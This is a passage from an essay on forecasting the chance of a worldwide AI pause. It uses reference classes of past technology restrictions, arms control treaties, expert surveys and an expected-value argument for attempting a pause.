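A more systematic sample, the 24 military technologies in the comparison of arms control agreements, gives two very different rates. States reached some limit on all sixteen that were widely used and easy to tell from their civilian versions. Laplace's rule gives 17/18, or 94 per cent, for the next technology like those. States reached a treaty on only one of the five that were widely used and hard to tell apart, which gives 2/7, or 29 per cent. Most of these agreements set caps or rules, so both figures overstate the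 chance of abandoning a technology altogether.

The class of technologies with few producers is the most favourable to a pause and the least studied. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that people can stop AI if they target the chips. Nobody seems to have listed the technologies that depended on so few suppliers, so there is no rate to quote. AI may also leave this class. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and companies automate their research, and that much of this would be irreversible. If so, the chance of success falls over time, whereas Laplace's rule assumes it is constant.

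The best reference class is one whose members share a feature that affects the outcome. For AI, the lack of substitutes and the difficulty of checking compliance are better features to use than generality alone, although general technologies often have both. A forecaster who cannot choose between classes can take a weighted average of the probabilities they suggest. This tends to rule out very low forecasts, because giving a quarter of the weight to a class that suggests 30 per cent keeps the average at or above 7.5 per cent, whatever the other classes suggest.

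### Forecasts of different events

Current forecasts vary just as much depending on which event they cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because both were already on the market. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 29 forecasters put the chance that the United States and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 5 per cent. Neither a release restriction nor a treaty would amount to forgoing AI, and a signed treaty might not last.

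### Errors in using the record

Counting one technology twice makes the record look longer than it is. *Economic Transformations* lists the railway and the iron steamship separately from the steam engine, the car and the aeroplane separately from the internal combustion engine, and the internet separately from the computer. Merging these entries leaves 19 technologies and raises Laplace's figure from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. The same error can inflate the number of attempts. The French and British plans for aviation were part of one conference, so they should count as one attempt.

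Local failures do not belong in a count of worldwide attempts. The car bans in Graubünden, Prince Edward Island and Bermuda left everyone outside free to drive. Adding them to the two worldwide attempts would make five failures and cut the forecast in the example from 8 to 5 per cent. Italy's long refusal of nuclear power is equally poor evidence that the whole world could refuse it.

Something can also be worth attempting even if nobody has done it before. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median expert sees a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Suppose that a pause had only a 2 per cent chance of holding but would halve that risk. Attempting it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, preventing roughly 800,000 expected deaths. That benefit would have to be weighed against the drawbacks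 of trying and the benefits that a successful pause would delay. A failed attempt can also leave something useful behind. Eleven years after the Baruch Plan, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the body Baruch had wanted but still inspects nuclear material around the world.
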